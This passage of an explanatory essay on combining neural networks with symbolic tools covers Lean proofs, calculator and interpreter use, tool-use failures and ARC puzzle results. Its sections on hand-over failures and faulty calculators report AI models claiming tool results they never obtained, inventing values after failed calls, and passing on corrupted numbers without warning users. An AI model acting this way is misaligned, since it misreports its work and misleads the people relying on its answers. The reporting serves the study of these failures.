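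A model can also make a solver faster. Szeider and his colleagues asked language models to suggest extra constraints that would shrink the search, then tested each one on small examples and kept the best. One problem was to schedule golfers into groups over several weeks so that no two play together twice. A constraint that fixed everyone's group in the second week let the solver finish in three minutes on cases it hadn't solved in ten hours. Such a constraint can exclude valid solutions, so the original search runs in parallel.

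They also checked whether the models were only remembering a well-known puzzle. Turning the golfers into zoo animals did not make the models' suggestions worse, but replacing all the names with abstract symbols did. This resembles the Blocksworld result but is milder. Unlike the solver's work, the models' suggestions depend on what the words mean.

By the autumn of 2026, general models were producing Lean proofs of famous theorems. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but not in a form exact enough for Lean to check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days under one researcher.

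On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. The communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

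An agent can use Lean the way a chatbot uses a calculator. It writes a proof, runs the checker through a tool call, and reads the errors as text. In AlphaProof, by contrast, a search program was in control and called the network for suggestions. Putting the network in control favours Kautz's view that tools are enough over the view that hybrids need a closer connection between their parts. Lean gives a network no gradient, so neither the agent nor AlphaProof relies on a differentiable link between the network and the logic.

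The 2025 Olympiad results suggest that much of the progress came from the networks rather than from Lean. The networks had learned to construct long arguments in English. Lean's contribution is clearer in long proofs. A model that got 99.99% of its lines right would still make about 1,700 mistakes in 17 million lines, and a single mistake can invalidate a proof. With a checker, the model can find and repair each mistake before building on it, and people can accept the proof without trusting the model.

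Special-purpose systems are still useful. Duan and colleagues' program solved each geometry problem from the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads in under 20 seconds, probably with far less computation than a large language model would need.

### What a checker can't catch

Lean checks that a proof proves the formal statement at the top of the file, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. This risk is small for a famous theorem because the statement is short enough for mathematicians to inspect, along with the definitions behind it. The kernel checks the millions of other lines.

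Mistranslation is a larger risk when a model translates problems in bulk. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator that Hubert and colleagues built for AlphaProof got 60% of 50 olympiad problems right on its first attempt. It got 81.3% right in algebra but 33.3% in combinatorics, where a problem often describes a game or a process in words. In geometry, Gemini translated 33 of 44 problems into AlphaGeometry 2's language. Newer models probably do better, but a wrong translation is hard to notice. Hubert and colleagues caught some by having AlphaProof quickly try to prove or refute each statement, since a statement that is trivial or false is unlikely to be a faithful translation of an olympiad problem. This doesn't catch a translation that states a different hard problem.

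People make these mistakes too. Before Szeider used his collection of 101 constraint problems, he and his colleagues had to clarify 31 ambiguous descriptions and correct 19 of the experts' reference solutions. If the 70% score for fixed methods was measured before these corrections, some of the agent's advantage comes from the corrections.

A small change in a problem's meaning can also look like a discovery. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 olympiad problem didn't need one of the given conditions, so Trinh and colleagues reported a more general theorem. The theorem places a certain point P on the line through B and C, but it doesn't guarantee that P lies between them, which the original problem asks solvers to prove.

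Some problems can't be expressed in the formal language. AlphaGeometry's first language could express 66% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and its second could express 88%. The remaining 12% involve solid figures, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unlimited number of points. Even a correct description can be impractical, because a solver may take days on one description of a problem and seconds on another.

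Outside mathematics and software, the main difficulty is often that nobody can write the checker. Programs are easy to test when there are worked examples to reproduce, as in program search on the ARC puzzles. Szeider gives the contrasting example of a school timetable. Almost anyone can say that it should be fair, but few people could write constraints that define fairness. A critic of the kind Kambhampati and colleagues propose could confirm that no teacher has two classes at once, but the staff would still have to judge whether the timetable was fair.

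## What happens to a model's reasoning when it delegates

Supporters of tool calls assume that a model can hand its arithmetic to a calculator without affecting the rest of its reasoning. Tzamos's comparison with aeroplanes implies instead that a system which never computes will also be worse at deciding what to compute. Researchers have tested whether delegating affects reasoning by giving a model the same problems with and without a tool, and by giving it tools that return wrong results.

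### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, describe a failure they call tool-induced myopia, in which a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute. To look for it, they had GPT-5 pick 1,679 problems that code can help with but not fully solve from four collections of competition mathematics. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,000 of these problems, with and without each company's own interpreter.

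One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra and found the set from 6 to 11, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a Python script that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for each starting number up to a limit. The script also found the sets that start at 1 and 2, and the model concluded that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

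The answer is right, but a search up to a limit proves nothing about larger numbers. A short argument covers them. In a set that starts at *n*, any two of the products add up to at least 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2, while the third is at most *n*² + 9*n* + 20. The first expression is larger whenever *n* is above 6, so no set starting above 6 can work.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues counted correct final answers and judged the reasoning behind them in three ways. First, GPT-5 read a model's two solutions to a problem, one with code and one without, in random order. It checked both for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and calculation, and picked the one with fewer errors. Second, GPT-5 counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. Third, a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps rated whether each step was correct.

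| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Judge preferred solution without code | Judge preferred solution with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
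| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% | 47.6% |

When the models used code, their average accuracy rose, by up to 19.3 points for o4-mini, but their reasoning looked slightly worse. The share of missing steps rose from 46.2% to 48.8%, and the step checker's score fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. The models made arithmetic errors less often, but they made unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions more often.

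The judge preferred solutions that used code for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which were also the two that gained most from code. This complicates the account, and the averages obscure it. Both models did get worse on the other two measures, so the measures conflict in the cases that matter most.

Each measure also has weaknesses. GPT-5 chose the problems, took the test and acted as judge. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 problems, they both agreed with only 76.2% of GPT-5's choices. Counting missing steps penalises a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. The step checker gave GPT-4.1 mini 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such checkers struggle with long solutions. All three measures cover only what a model wrote down, which may not include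 every step it worked through.

The researchers themselves read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, all of which had the right answer but had done badly on the other measures. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of these 70 solutions. That confirms that the failure exists, but it doesn't show how common it is, because the solutions were picked for looking suspicious.

Reasoning also looked worse on problems where a model called the interpreter more often. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take this as a sign that tool use makes reasoning worse, but harder problems probably require more calls and also lead to more gaps in the reasoning.

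Whether the gaps matter depends on the task. AIME answers are whole numbers, and a computer search is a fine way to find them. But someone who needs a proof, or has to decide whether to trust the answer, needs the missing argument.

### Whether the fault lies in the training

Training can improve the reasoning of a model that delegates, which suggests that delegation itself isn't what weakens it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code results only as helpful hints. The judge then preferred the model's solutions to those of the ordinary tool-using version 52.7% of the time, but correct answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was further training on pairs of solutions with the same results, one using code as an aid and the other rewritten to rely on it. After this, the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and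 correct answers rose slightly, to 27.6%.

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, changed the training more directly. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a right answer however many tool calls it took, so a model has no reason to do easy steps itself. Fang and Sun, who work at the travel company Trip.com, subtracted a penalty for calls:

λ sin(π*N* / 2*N*ₘₐₓ)

Here *N* is the number of calls, *N*ₘₐₓ is the limit of four, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is 0.38λ for one call, 0.71λ for two and λ for four, so the first call adds the most. It applies only to right answers on problems that the model solves in more than a fifth of its attempts, so calls on harder problems carry no penalty.

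A simple penalty of this kind can backfire, because this training compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt at an easy problem is right, the rewards differ only by the penalties, so the training pushes the model away from right answers that used more calls than average. Fang and Sun therefore score correctness and calls separately. They cap the score for calls at 99% of the size of the score for correctness, plus a small allowance, so saving calls rarely outweighs being right.

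They compared two small Qwen models trained this way with the same models trained on the ordinary reward. On the GSM8K school word problems, the larger model's calls fell from 0.83 per problem to 0.02, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. Accuracy on another contest fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

When the researchers refused every call to the interpreter, the model with the new training still scored 4.8 points higher than the other on the 2024 AIME. This suggests that it had learned to do more of the reasoning itself. But the contest has only 30 problems, so the lead is about one and a half problems. Both models were also trained with an interpreter, so the result doesn't show that a model trained with a tool reasons better than one trained without it.

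AdaTIR's results also show that access to a tool can hurt a model that lacks suitable training. Before any reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen model solved 61.9% of the GSM8K problems in words but only 17.3% when it had the interpreter. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found a similar loss in other models and tried to find its cause. They took GSM8K problems, added sentences that were on topic but irrelevant to the answer, and then introduced the parts of a tool call one at a time.

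| What the model had | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words only | 90.7% | 91.4% | 85.4% |
| A prompt in tool-call format, but no tool | 86.8% | 78.6% | 84.8% |
| Calls to a dummy tool with no useful output | 48.8% | 50.9% | 30.6% |
| Calls to a working calculator | 76.6% | 75.8% | 52.1% |
| Calls that always return the right final answer | 82.2% | 93.4% | 89.2% |

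Zhang and colleagues call the accuracy lost by making calls at all the "tool-use tax", and in their figures it exceeds the gain from the calculator's results. The third row probably exaggerates the loss, because a dummy result can mislead a model as well as interrupt it. But the comparison between words and a working calculator doesn't depend on that row, and the gap for GPT-4.1 mini was just as wide on the original problems, at 93.2% in words against 75.4% with the calculator. Even when every call returned the right final answer, GPT-4.1 mini did worse than it had in words. The arithmetic in these problems is easy, so a calculator has little to correct. The large gains from code interpreters came mostly with weaker models or heavier calculations.

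Habits learned in training also separate good tool users from poor ones. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* that stronger models more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal. Training on examples of these habits helped two of the three models tested. It raised one small Qwen model's accuracy by 10.7% after reinforcement learning, but made a newer one worse.

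These results suggest that training is the main cause. The same kind of model can lose most of its ability or improve when it gets an interpreter, depending on what it has practised. None of these studies gives a current frontier model the same practice with and without tools, which would be the decisive comparison.

### Three failures at the hand-over

Better reasoning doesn't help if something goes wrong between the model and the tool. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) list three such failures in *Position*, a paper on certified correctness in problems with strict rules, and credit the list to Kambhampati and colleagues' work on planning. They don't report how often these failures happen, but other researchers have measured some of the rates.

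Suppose a payroll assistant has to calculate pay for someone who worked 37.5 hours at £20 an hour, with time and a half after 35 hours. The right amount is 35 × 20 + 2.5 × 30 = £775.

A model sometimes reports a tool's result without calling the tool. For example, an assistant writes that the calculator gives £765 when it never ran the calculator. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports how often 13 models did this in runs that ended with a wrong answer. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and one Qwen model, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for a version of Llama.

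The harness caused many of these failures. The companies' closed models had 469 wrong runs with no completed tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the final answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer contained the result the model expected. One Qwen model called its tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with the standard tool-calling interface.

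A model can also make up a result when a tool call returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), this happened in 10% to 14% of cases overall, depending on the instructions. The rate reached 46.5% when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value for lack of permission. It was 1.2% or less when the tool reported an error. Clear error messages are therefore a simple and effective fix.

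Models make unnecessary tool calls more often than they miss useful ones, at least for multiplication. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models called a calculator far more often than they needed to, and two called it every time, but a Mistral model missed most of the calls that would have helped. A small Llama model changed 166 correct answers to wrong ones after using the calculator.

The assistant can **formalise the problem wrongly**. If it asks the calculator for 37.5 × 30, it gets 1,125, which is the correct product but doesn't answer the question. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) provided early evidence of this failure. Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 original science and mathematics problems at school and college level. They gave them to GPT-4 with one of the two plug-ins, so that it could either send calculations to Wolfram's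 software or write and run Python.

Davis's follow-up, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), breaks down the scores. GPT-4 got 47 problems completely right with Wolfram Alpha and 53 with Code Interpreter. It did worst on Davis's 32 numerical problems, where exact calculation should have helped, getting only 6 right with Wolfram Alpha and 10 with Code Interpreter. On 20 numerical problems by Aaronson, it got 13 and 12 right, respectively.

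Davis and Aaronson concluded that the plug-ins helped GPT-4 significantly, but that it "often has trouble formulating problems in a way that elicits useful answers". GPT-4 is long out of date, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all of Szeider's constraint problems. But models still have this trouble. Most of the faulty programs in Tong and colleagues' tests ran without an error and returned a wrong answer.

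**Overriding the result.** The calculator returns 775, but the assistant reports £750 because it has already reasoned that 37.5 × 20 = 750. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to reason with Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and a tool result. In over half of these conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. For every model and set of problems, at least 15% of all errors came from ignoring a correct tool result.

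One of these problems is to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 through its own reasoning and kept that answer.

Xu and colleagues tried to predict which results deserve trust from how confidently the model wrote the code. Their software takes the highest probability that the network gave to any token at each position in the code, and computes the geometric mean:

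*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a geometric mean of 0.52, so one doubtful token lowers the score a lot. If *C* is above a threshold, the software inserts an instruction to accept the result, and otherwise an instruction to think again. This method raised accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points on average for eight models, without further training.

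### Forced calls and binding results

Kong and colleagues think that advice like this leaves too much to the model. They want the harness to trigger the call under fixed conditions and treat the result as final. In the payroll example, the software would run the calculation for every payslip and print the calculator's number directly, so the assistant could not skip the call or change the result.

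Their full design works like this:

1. A neural network proposes a solution.
2. A verifier checks it against the rules. If the solution passes, the system returns it.
3. If it fails, the verifier reports what is wrong, such as two 5s in one row of a Sudoku, and the network tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver takes over.

The proposal resembles LLM-Modulo's loop of critics, with a symbolic solver added as a fallback. Every answer the user sees has either passed the verifier or come from the solver, so no output can break the rules, however bad the network is. On Sudokus with fewer clues than those in its training, the best purely neural solver that Kong and colleagues discuss got 89.5% right. With a verifier, the other 10.5% go to the symbolic solver, and every answer is correct.

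They recommend this only where people can state the rules exactly, checking takes little compute and mistakes have serious consequences. Sudoku meets these conditions, but a conventional program solves a puzzle in a few millionths of a second, while the network takes about a hundredth of a second. The fastest reliable system therefore doesn't use the network. The design is more useful where the solver is slow or where a network has to read the puzzle from a photograph.

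The guarantee also covers only the rules as written. Forced calls and binding results prevent a model from skipping the tool or overriding it, but they don't correct a wrong formalisation. If the assistant supplies 37.5 × 30, a binding result makes things worse because nothing later in the process can reject £1,125.

### Faulty calculators

To reject £1,125, a model needs some sense that the number is too large. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested for this sense with a calculator that was deliberately wrong. People usually know roughly what to expect from a calculation. They can tell that 120 × 131 should be above 10,000 and end in zero, even if they couldn't give the answer, 15,720.

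Sun and colleagues gave five models of the time 300 sums such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the calculator's result. In the faulty version, the result had one wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might be 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. With these faulty results, their accuracy was as much as 47 percentage points lower than without a calculator.

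When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a warning that the tool can make mistakes raised its accuracy with the faulty calculator from 46% to 81%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were already above 85% and gained only two or three points.

The models relied only partly on a sense of quantity to spot errors. They rejected results whose digits looked different from those of the right answer more often than results that were far from it in value. They also rejected far fewer wrong results when the right answer was above a million. However, the larger models could often tell that a result was wrong even when they couldn't do the sum correctly.

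Newer models still accept wrong results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 calculations and a code interpreter. They secretly multiplied or divided every number the interpreter printed by a random factor, and reversed the sign in half the cases. The models reported the wrong number 35.5% of the time with factors of up to 2, and 24.5% of the time with factors between 2 and 101. With the smaller factors, they gave the wrong number 33.5% of the time even on calculations they got right without a tool. Rates ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano.

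The models noticed reversed signs much more easily than wrong sizes. They accepted about half of the wrong results that had the right sign. They also accepted more errors in logarithms and powers than in addition, where the answer's size is easier to judge.

An inability to recognise wrong numbers explains only part of this. Six of the models adopted a wrong output 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output was presented as information from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but the gap is very large. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, which mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where they reported the wrong number. In most of these runs, the models had also written down the right one. Yet across the code and search tests, the 14 models warned the user in only 4.2% of the final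 answers that contained a corrupted result.

Similarly, in three open models, a simple linear formula applied to the networks' internal values could distinguish correct tool results from corrupted ones almost perfectly. Adjusting those values in the direction of doubt made the models accept fewer wrong results, but it didn't reliably make their answers more accurate. Training hasn't taught the models to act on the information their networks contain.

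Telling models to check conflicting results with further calls reduced acceptance from 40.2% to 30.4%, without harming accuracy when the interpreter worked properly. Forcing a check had a larger effect in a small test in *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), which gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and corrupted one tool result per attempt.

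| Checking | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Model must reconsider before answering | 100% | 100% |
| Model may ask a fresh copy to review the result | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Model may check with a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Both models got every problem right when the tools worked, except in a few attempts where Haiku never submitted an answer. The optional checks were nearly always right, but the models called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 attempts. This supports Kong and colleagues' case for making checks compulsory.

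However, the errors were easy for the compulsory check to catch. The problems were simple enough to solve without tools, and the fault occurred only once, so in 11 of 55 attempts the model got the correct value just by repeating the call. A tool that is wrong every time would be harder to catch.

Models sometimes choose to check a tool's result. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 accepted a false tool result in 14 of 24 conversations, and in 7 of 24 in a repeat of the test four days later. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never accepted a false result. The instructions in that run also invited the model to check, so the invitation may have mattered as much as the tool.

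Training works better on obvious tool errors than on hidden ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that an earlier project raised agents' recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86% by training them on failed tool calls. Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods to stop models from accepting plausible but wrong search results, and the best method lowered the acceptance rate by less than five points.

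These experiments are less artificial than they may seem, even though real calculators almost never make mistakes. A working calculator given the wrong expression also returns a plausible number that answers the wrong question, and the model has to notice this in the same way. Search results and reports from other AI models are often wrong themselves. It therefore makes sense to require a model to accept an exact program's result once something has checked the program's input, but not to require it to accept whatever a tool returns.

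### People who offload

Psychologists have studied a similar trade-off in people who use cognitive offloading, which means using a physical action, such as writing a reminder in a calendar, to reduce the mental work of a task. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) summarises the research. In three experiments led by Sandra Grinschgl, with 172 participants each, people who offloaded more did better on the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test in advance and had to offload anyway, the memory disadvantage almost disappeared. Another study linked habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory.

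Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and programmers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors the researchers had planted in both. They finished the programming faster with the chatbot. But they found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written alone, and spent 20% less time looking. Understanding fell most among people who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task.

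In both people and models, the harm to reasoning depends on how they use the help. Grinschgl's participants remembered what they needed when they knew they would need it, and GPT-4.1's written reasoning improved when it was instructed to treat code as a hint. But people can lose a skill through lack of practice, whereas a model's weights stay the same however often it calls a calculator. A call can therefore affect a model's reasoning only on the problem at hand. A lasting dependence has to come from training, which Fang and Sun changed.

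## What puzzles and robots show about combining the two

Combining neural pattern recognition with symbolic reasoning helps most when each can solve problems the other can't. If a model's network can already do everything its tools do, it gains little from them, however well it uses them. Supporters of hybrids think the two methods do differ in this way, while people who expect one network to learn both skills expect the difference to fade as networks improve. Researchers have tested this mainly on a family of grid puzzles, and more recently on a simulated robot.

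### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a machine reasons about problems unlike any it has seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain several grey shapes, and the second might contain the same shapes with the largest one coloured red.

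Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* why these puzzles are hard for both traditions. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and two to six examples are too few to train a network in the usual way. To keep the puzzles fair, the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement. Two people who tried the original hidden test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly contest that grew out of the puzzles. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025, usually combine two or more rules, but at least two untrained people solved each of them.

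A program can look for the rule by building candidate programs out of simple operations, such as "find the shapes" or "recolour", and testing each one on the examples. But with 100 operations to choose from, there are ten billion possible five-step programs. Chollet proposes guiding this search with learned intuition, using a trained network to judge which operation is worth trying next. If the network could narrow each choice to three operations, only 243 programs would remain. AlphaGeometry divides the work in much the same way.

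### Writing a rule or guessing the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, tested whether the two approaches solve different puzzles. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same puzzles. One copy learned induction, which here means writing a Python program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The other learned transduction, writing out the answer grid without stating a rule. For the puzzle with the grey shapes, the induction model would write code that measures every shape and recolours the largest. The transduction model would produce the finished grid, one cell at a time.

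The software can test a program on the examples before relying on it. Li and colleagues therefore had the first network write up to 20,000 programs per puzzle, threw away those that got an example wrong, and ran the others on the new grid. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer on the new grid. The software can't test the second network's direct predictions this way, but that network always produces an answer. The combined system tried programs first and used the direct prediction when no program fitted.

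On 400 puzzles, with two tries at each, the programs solved 38.0% and the direct predictions 43.0%. Together they solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. To rule out luck, Li and colleagues trained many models of each type from different random starting points. Only models of the same type tended to solve the same puzzles.

A second collection, which sorts puzzles by concept, helps explain the difference. Programs did best at counting, while direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. Programs also had an advantage when a puzzle combined several ideas. Li and colleagues compare this split to fast and slow thinking in people and suggest that it may come from the problems themselves rather than from the design of the solver.

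That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. They admit that in theory the difference shouldn't exist, because with unlimited training both networks should converge on the same answers. Their scores suggest that this had begun to happen. An early, weaker pair solved 11.07% and 13.50% of the puzzles separately and 19.50% together, so the two overlapped on at most about 5% of the puzzles, less than half of what either network solved. The same calculation for the final pair gives an overlap of up to 24%, which would be more than half.

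Still, combining the two helped at the time. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), which Chollet co-wrote, found that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40% and every top score came from a combination. The benefit also depended on computing power. On the contest's own hardware, Li and colleagues could try only a few hundred programs per puzzle. Programs then solved 4% of puzzles, direct prediction 18%, and the two together 19%.

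### A solver without a neural network

Both of Li and colleagues' solvers are neural networks, and the only symbolic part is the Python interpreter that runs the programs. Case and Danger's AlexNot, a 2026 system, has no neural network. It evolves a population of candidate programs by changing them at random and keeping the better ones. The best program is the one that gives the shortest exact account of the examples, which favors rules that are both simple and accurate. Hand-written pattern-matchers suggest which operations to try, a job Chollet would give to a neural network.

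AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles. The third-place entry in the 2025 contest scored 12.64%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, but the contest used hidden puzzles, so the comparison is rough. AlexNot needed 30 seconds on an ordinary processor per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

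| Puzzles | Programs only | Direct prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 400 public puzzles | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.75% |
| The same method on contest hardware | 4% | 18% | 19% |
| AlexNot and NVARC, ARC-AGI-2 | 13.33% | 24.03% | 31.53% |

The scores in the last row come from different sets of puzzles. AlexNot's score comes from public ones, and the other two scores may come from different hidden sets, so some of the 7.5-point gain may not be real. But a purely symbolic system that costs almost nothing seems to have solved puzzles that the best neural entry of 2025 missed. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

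Scores have since risen far beyond these. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the contest results of 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle before answering. Li and colleagues had already used test-time adaptation without symbolic reasoning, raising the direct-prediction network's score from 29.1% to 39.3% by training it further on each puzzle's own examples. The 2026 results don't include separate scores for the two techniques, so it's unclear which mattered more.

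### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by trial and error. People can finish all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. We would expect this result if LeCun is right that language models lack a model of the world, because a player has to foresee what each move will do. Scores then rose within months.

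| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that no earlier model had reached 100%.

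The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* blamed much of the trouble that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had with the games on the harness discarding its reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, but Astra's results support the explanation. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the adapted harness, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. The adapted harness supplies no rules or solver for the games, so symbolic software doesn't account for the difference.

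Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which a program trying moves blindly couldn't do.

### Astra's notes

The notes that Astra wrote for itself are the most interesting result for this debate. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games in a compact shorthand it made up as it played. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists three changes, in order, to the parts coloured 8 and 10. Another note pairs each operation with the coordinates of the control that performs it. In a different game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize calls such notes a symbolic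 model of the game but says the shorthand isn't a full programming language.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because an OpenAI product was now building and using the kind of symbolic world model he had long called for. But he said the key question was how robust the ability is, complained that outsiders don't know how the system works, and expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answer.

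People who think one network can learn both kinds of thinking can cite the same notes as evidence. On their reading, symbols mattered, but a trained network produced them without engineers building them in, much as Llama 3 70B developed variables for patterns like ABA. In the standard harness, no solver or interpreter ran the notes. Astra wrote them as text, read them back and worked out what followed from them.

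The notes may also matter less than they seem to, because Astra scored far higher when it could keep its private reasoning than when the notes were its only memory. That reasoning may use the same shorthand, but ARC Prize couldn't see it. So the notes show that Astra can describe a game in symbols, but not how much its success depends on doing so.

In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra also wrote ordinary programs to use as tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the board. ARC Prize's post gives no score for this set-up, so it doesn't show how much the tools helped.

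The yearly contest gives a better idea of how code can help a weaker network. Its leader on ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026 was The Duck, a small language model from the team Tufa Labs. According to ARC Prize, the software turns the game state into Python variables, and the model plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness. The two may not have faced the same games, and the winning entry may differ from the mid-year one. Even so, a small model with an interpreter can apparently score close to a much larger model without one, at least in games with exact rules.

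### A robot that plays the Tower of Hanoi

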